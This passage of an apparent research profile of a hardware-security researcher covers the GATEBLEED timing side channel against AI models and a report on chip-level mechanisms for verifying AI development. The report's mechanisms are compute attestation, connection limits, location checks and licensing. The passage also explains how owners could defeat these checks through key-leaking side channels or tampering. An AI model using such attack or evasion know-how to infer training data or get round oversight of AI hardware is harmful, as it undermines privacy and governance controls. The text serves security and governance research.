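Kurian and colleagues suggested several defences, such as adding dummy operations at random or changing the order in which the chip runs layers, but left developing them to future work. They reported the vulnerability to Google, which had partly funded the research.

### GATEBLEED

The GATEBLEED attack needs no probe and targets information about a model's training data. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* lists Joshua Kalyanapu as first author and Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, an assistant professor there, as corresponding author. Her group led the work, and Aysu was a co-author. The group also led FEATUREBLEED, which followed in February 2026.

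The attack exploits Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit that Intel has built into its server processors since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable chips. To save energy, the processor powers the unit down in stages when programs stop using it. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that a multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 when it must power up from successively deeper stages. Intel had not documented this behavior. A program can therefore time one of its own multiplications to tell how recently another program on the same processor core used AMX.

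This matters for models that process some inputs differently from others, such as early-exit networks, which stop partway through if they are already confident of their answer. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was one of them. Trying to find this out is called membership inference. It could reveal that a hospital's model was trained on a particular patient's scan, or help an author show that a company trained a model on a copyrighted book.

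Kalyanapu and colleagues tested membership inference on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had 24 layers and could stop after 12. On a balanced set, the attack was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. These false alarms would be a serious problem in a search for rare members. If 100 of 10,000 records were in the training data, the attack would flag 78 of them and 1,584 others, so fewer than one in 20 flagged records would be a member.

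The attack was better at identifying which path an input had taken. With a six-layer image classifier, it recognized early exits with 99.72% accuracy, even though the short and long paths took essentially the same total time. The researchers also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to one of several subnetworks. They could always tell which of two experts had run if one had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy fell to 90% with a difference of five layers, 69% with three, and chance level with two.

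The tests used small models under conditions that favored the attacker, who could send queries to the model and run a program on the same core. The mixture-of-experts model was trained on only 784 English sentences. In a shorter 2026 article, also called *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues describe the 100% result for experts and the 81% result for membership as upper bounds for their setup. A table in that article lists the membership-test model as having a billion parameters, but the dimensions in the original paper imply about ten million weights in its layers. How well the attack would work on a large commercial model is unknown.

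Kalyanapu and colleagues also combined the timing gap with Spectre, a known processor vulnerability, to read a server's memory over a busy network. The attack read only one bit every 15 seconds, but this was still 70,000 times faster than an earlier method on the same network.

They reported the flaw to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that removes the deepest power-down stages. According to the 2026 article, this partly blocks the attack over a network but leaves membership inference from the same machine possible. Keeping AMX fully on would fix the flaw but use up to 12% more power, and keeping it in its deepest power-down stage would make programs take 35% longer. The researchers recommend resetting AMX whenever the processor switches between programs, which uses 2% to 12% more power and stops the attacks on AI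 models, but not the other uses of the flaw.

GATEBLEED also argues that existing privacy defences do not help, because they protect a model's outputs, which the attack does not use. This is true of hiding confidence scores but doubtful for differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the weights. The weights determine when a model exits early, so the same limit should apply to what an attacker can learn from the timing.

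### MithrilAI

Aysu founded his start-up, MithrilAI, in 2023, between the group's masking papers and TPUXtract. The company has received an NSF grant. It gives him a commercial interest in what he researches, because demand for protected AI chips depends partly on how seriously companies take attacks such as TPUXtract. When NC State announced that attack, it identified him only as a professor and did not mention the company.

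## Hardware mechanisms for verifying AI development, from 2024

In August 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, held a workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They discussed whether AI chips could help outsiders check how companies and governments develop AI, and perhaps enforce limits on it. Aysu and nine others then wrote a report that drew on the discussion. Several of them came from his field. Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek had worked with Lejla Batina on extracting neural networks from processors, and Kanad Basu had written papers with Aysu. Patrick Schaumont, Aysu's doctoral adviser, attended the workshop but did not help write the report.

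*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function built on AI hardware or its firmware that reports or limits how the hardware is used. The paper focuses on hardware because it is physical and hard to get, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and in 2023, high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

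According to a footnote, Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins contributed equally. Aysu is the sixth author, and the report does not identify the parts he wrote. His CV lists the paper under ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The venue was an ICML workshop on technical AI governance, where O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk on July 19, 2025.

### Measuring work and counting chips

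From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties above a lower threshold, 10²⁵. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both rules rely on developers' own figures, which regulators have no independent technical way to check.

The chips could supply the figures instead. A security module on each chip would generate two matching keys, keep the private one and give the public one to the auditor. A meter would count clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the module would sign the count with the private key. The auditor could then use the public key to confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. Such a signed statement by a device about its own state or activity is called an attestation.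 AI chips already have counters for finding bugs and improving performance, but users can reset them, so an auditor would need a more secure kind.

Ideally, a trusted execution environment would collect these measurements. This hardware feature isolates a program so that even the machine's operator cannot read its data or change its results. It could also let a regulator test a model without seeing its weights, and keep the tests hidden from the developer, who then could not train the model to pass them. Nvidia's H100 chip has such an environment, but O'Gara and colleagues note that training involves many chips, and that an auditor may learn little from one chip's report.

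A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so it would take about 11,600 such chips to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that time. An auditor with signed counts from every chip can add up the total. If the developer hands over counts from only half the chips, the total falls well below the threshold even though every signature is genuine.

The auditor therefore also needs to know which chips worked together. Training a leading model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to control those connections. In a "fixed set", the chips in a pod can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data, and blocks connections beyond a set number.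 Only an authorized body, such as a regulator, can change that number.

Encryption could enforce such limits, because chips without the right keys could not read the traffic. It would also protect a model's weights from anyone who tapped the connections. The H100 already has circuits to encrypt traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer, but it would probably need more circuits to encrypt its faster links to other AI chips.

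Both designs have practical problems. Chips in large clusters often fail, so a fixed set needs a safe way to accept replacements. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites that exchange little data. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to weaken connection limits and measurements of work more than location checks or licences. Ansari rates connection limits built into chips "speculative", the lowest of four readiness categories, and says signed measurements still need research and development.

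### Location checks and licences

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but some reach prohibited buyers through other countries. A location check could show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five traveling each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre typically covers about 200 km in a millisecond, which gives an estimated radius of about 1,000 km, though the chip could be farther away if the signal travels partly outside fibre.

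A circle of either size can include several countries, so the regulator would combine measurements from many landmarks and find where the circles overlap. Congestion and indirect routes slow the reply and make the overlap larger. The regulator could treat any chip that might be in a prohibited country as if it were there, but this would penalize honest owners with poor connections. Satellite links might be more accurate near borders, at extra cost.

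The check locates the private key, so if an owner could copy the key to another device, the reply would show only where that device was. Some developers also want to disconnect their data centers from the internet for security, which would make an online check difficult. Still, this is one of the more practical proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates a software version as feasible in the near term.

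Offline licensing goes further by limiting what the chip can do. A regulator or another licence provider would issue a digital file that states the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and how much work it allows. The provider signs the file, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can change. The chip also rejects licences for other chips and licences it has already used. As it runs, it counts down the permitted work. At 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, a licence for 30 days of continuous work would allow about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. When the cycles run out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

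The count must survive a loss of power, or the owner could restart the chip to get the allowance back. A secure clock could also make licences expire, so that owners could not stockpile them. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. O'Gara and colleagues present licensing as an option for cases where the risk justifies it, such as exports to countries where theft or resale is likely.

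### When the owner is the attacker

Companies usually buy secure chips to protect themselves from other people, but with these mechanisms the chip's owner may want to defeat the protection. Model extraction from cameras and phones poses a similar problem, but a company or government that wanted to hide a training run could have far more money and equipment than a phone buyer, and would have sole possession of its chips for years.

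O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers did not design today's trusted execution environments to withstand this. Signed measurements and location checks depend on a private key that the owner cannot read, so a side channel that revealed the key would let the owner forge reports. TPUXtract and GATEBLEED show that commercial chips leak other kinds of information, though neither attack recovered a signing key. The report suggests making keys harder to steal by keeping them in a small, separate security module and by designing trusted execution environments that do not share resources such as cache memory with the rest of the chip. It also calls for research on countermeasures to leaks through power use and electromagnetic emission.

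Side-channel protection also takes up space. One proposal would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for masking and other defences. Masking made the neural network circuits from Aysu's group several times larger. Those circuits perform a different kind of calculation, so the comparison is rough, but protection for the security blocks could likewise take up much more space than the basic circuit.

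The report also covers physical tampering, where the owner opens or alters the hardware. A tamper-resistant design makes this too expensive for some attackers, a tamper-evident one leaves traces an inspector can find, and a tamper-respondent one reacts, for instance by deleting its keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting chips in enclosures that detect intrusion with a fine electrical mesh or with radio waves. More drastic responses include breaking the chip's transistors with high voltage or igniting a thin reactive layer on its surface.

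A detector normally needs power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is off. Physical unclonable functions, which Aysu had used to identify small devices, can protect the chip even then. The chip would measure tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure and derive a key from them. Opening the enclosure would change the measurements, so the chip could no longer produce the key or decrypt the data it protects. Vincent Immler, Aysu's co-author on the report, had helped design such an enclosure in 2018. The SRAM version in Aysu's authentication protocol would not work here because it does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

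Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure must release heat while keeping attackers out, and technicians need to be able to replace faulty parts. False alarms could also be costly. If each chip gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

### Cost and delay

O'Gara and colleagues give no cost estimate, but consider it plausible that the mechanisms would add only a small percentage to the price of an AI chip, because the chips are already expensive. They worry more about delay, because manufacturers keep producing chips without the mechanisms. They therefore favor methods that could work on existing chips, for example through a firmware update.

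Such methods would be faster to introduce but probably easier for an owner to defeat. Ansari considers existing performance counters the cheapest way to measure a chip's work and the weakest against a determined owner. New hardware could be stronger, but it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to a 2024 estimate that Ansari cites.

Making new chips secure would not help inspectors locate old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. Chip-level controls mainly help with known chips, though location checks could also help track new ones.

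Finding hidden chips is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It traced only 15% of the total to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other controls do.

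### Surveillance and central control

The US government has tried to put a monitoring function into chips before. In the 1990s the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but let US agencies with legal authority listen in. Critics objected to its threat to privacy and its technical weaknesses, and the chip was never widely used.

O'Gara and colleagues accept that their mechanisms raise similar concerns. An agency that monitored AI chips could learn companies' secrets or leak them to competitors. If it could also restrict the chips, it might suppress lawful activities, and hackers who broke into its systems might gain the same power. Developers who feared leaks could also work faster and less carefully to stay ahead of rivals who might learn their methods.

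They reply that narrow rules and careful design can reduce these dangers. Monitoring would cover only large systems of high-performance chips, which most companies cannot afford. The chips would disclose as little as possible, ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. Changes to the mechanisms could require approval from several countries, and public designs would let developers check what the chips report. The report also recommends legal limits on officials' powers and a review of the rules at least yearly.

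Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, for example, that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves instead of sending data to regulators. This would protect privacy but give more power to whoever set the rules or issued the licences. The promise to monitor only a few chips may also not last. The report acknowledges that developers may one day train dangerous models on cheaper hardware. Governments would then have to monitor more of it or accept that the controls no longer worked.

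Ansari argues that engineering alone cannot settle these disputes. The ability to disable chips remotely would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot shut the facilities down remotely.

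### Evidence of tampering

Ansari also uses the IAEA as a model for how secure the hardware needs to be. No chip is guaranteed to withstand a government with a specialized laboratory. Ansari therefore proposes only that evading the rules should cost companies and criminal groups more than obeying them, and that tampering by a government should leave evidence inspectors can find. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so Ansari is more worried about sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could affect every chip in a production run.

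This standard is more realistic than perfect protection, but it depends on inspectors reaching the chips in time. O'Gara and colleagues would rather prevent tampering, because inspections can only be so thorough and, without prevention, everyone with access to the hardware would have to be trustworthy. They also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to get around limits on connections. If so, the difficulty of altering thousands of chips is less reassuring. Evidence is more useful against a government that wants to avoid being caught than against one that has decided to break an agreement openly.

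### The Oxford lab and Aysu's own views

Aysu is also a faculty affiliate of the Hardware AI Governance Lab at the University of Oxford, which is part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager and Amro Awad co-direct the lab. Awad and Aysu had already published two journal articles, in 2024 and 2025, about how several users can share FPGAs and other accelerators securely or fairly. James Petrie, a co-author of the 2025 report, is a research affiliate there.

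The lab plans to turn ideas about AI governance into hardware designs and then into early prototypes. It also studies how countries that do not trust each other could make agreements about AI without interrupting systems already in use. In May 2026, it expected to release its first "hardware governance design profile" late that year. As of early December, it is unclear whether the profile has been released.

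Aysu does not appear to have publicly stated a view of his own on AI risk or regulation. His homepage and Oxford profile describe his research, posts and awards. The closest he comes is the MithrilAI motto in his CV, "Trusted AI Needs Trusted Hardware", which is a case for both secure chips and the company's products.

In the report Aysu co-signed, O'Gara and colleagues go much further. They warn that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to develop, and that people could lose control of AI systems. They argue that governments may be better placed than companies to insist on strong safety standards, because competition pushes companies to release products quickly. They are more cautious about the mechanisms themselves, which they describe as tools that developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future". These are the joint positions of ten authors,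 and Aysu has not said publicly which positions he would defend on his own.

In 2025, Aysu gave a talk, reportedly titled "Untrusted Silicon, Untrusted AI", for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He might have explained his views further there, but no recording or text appears to be public.
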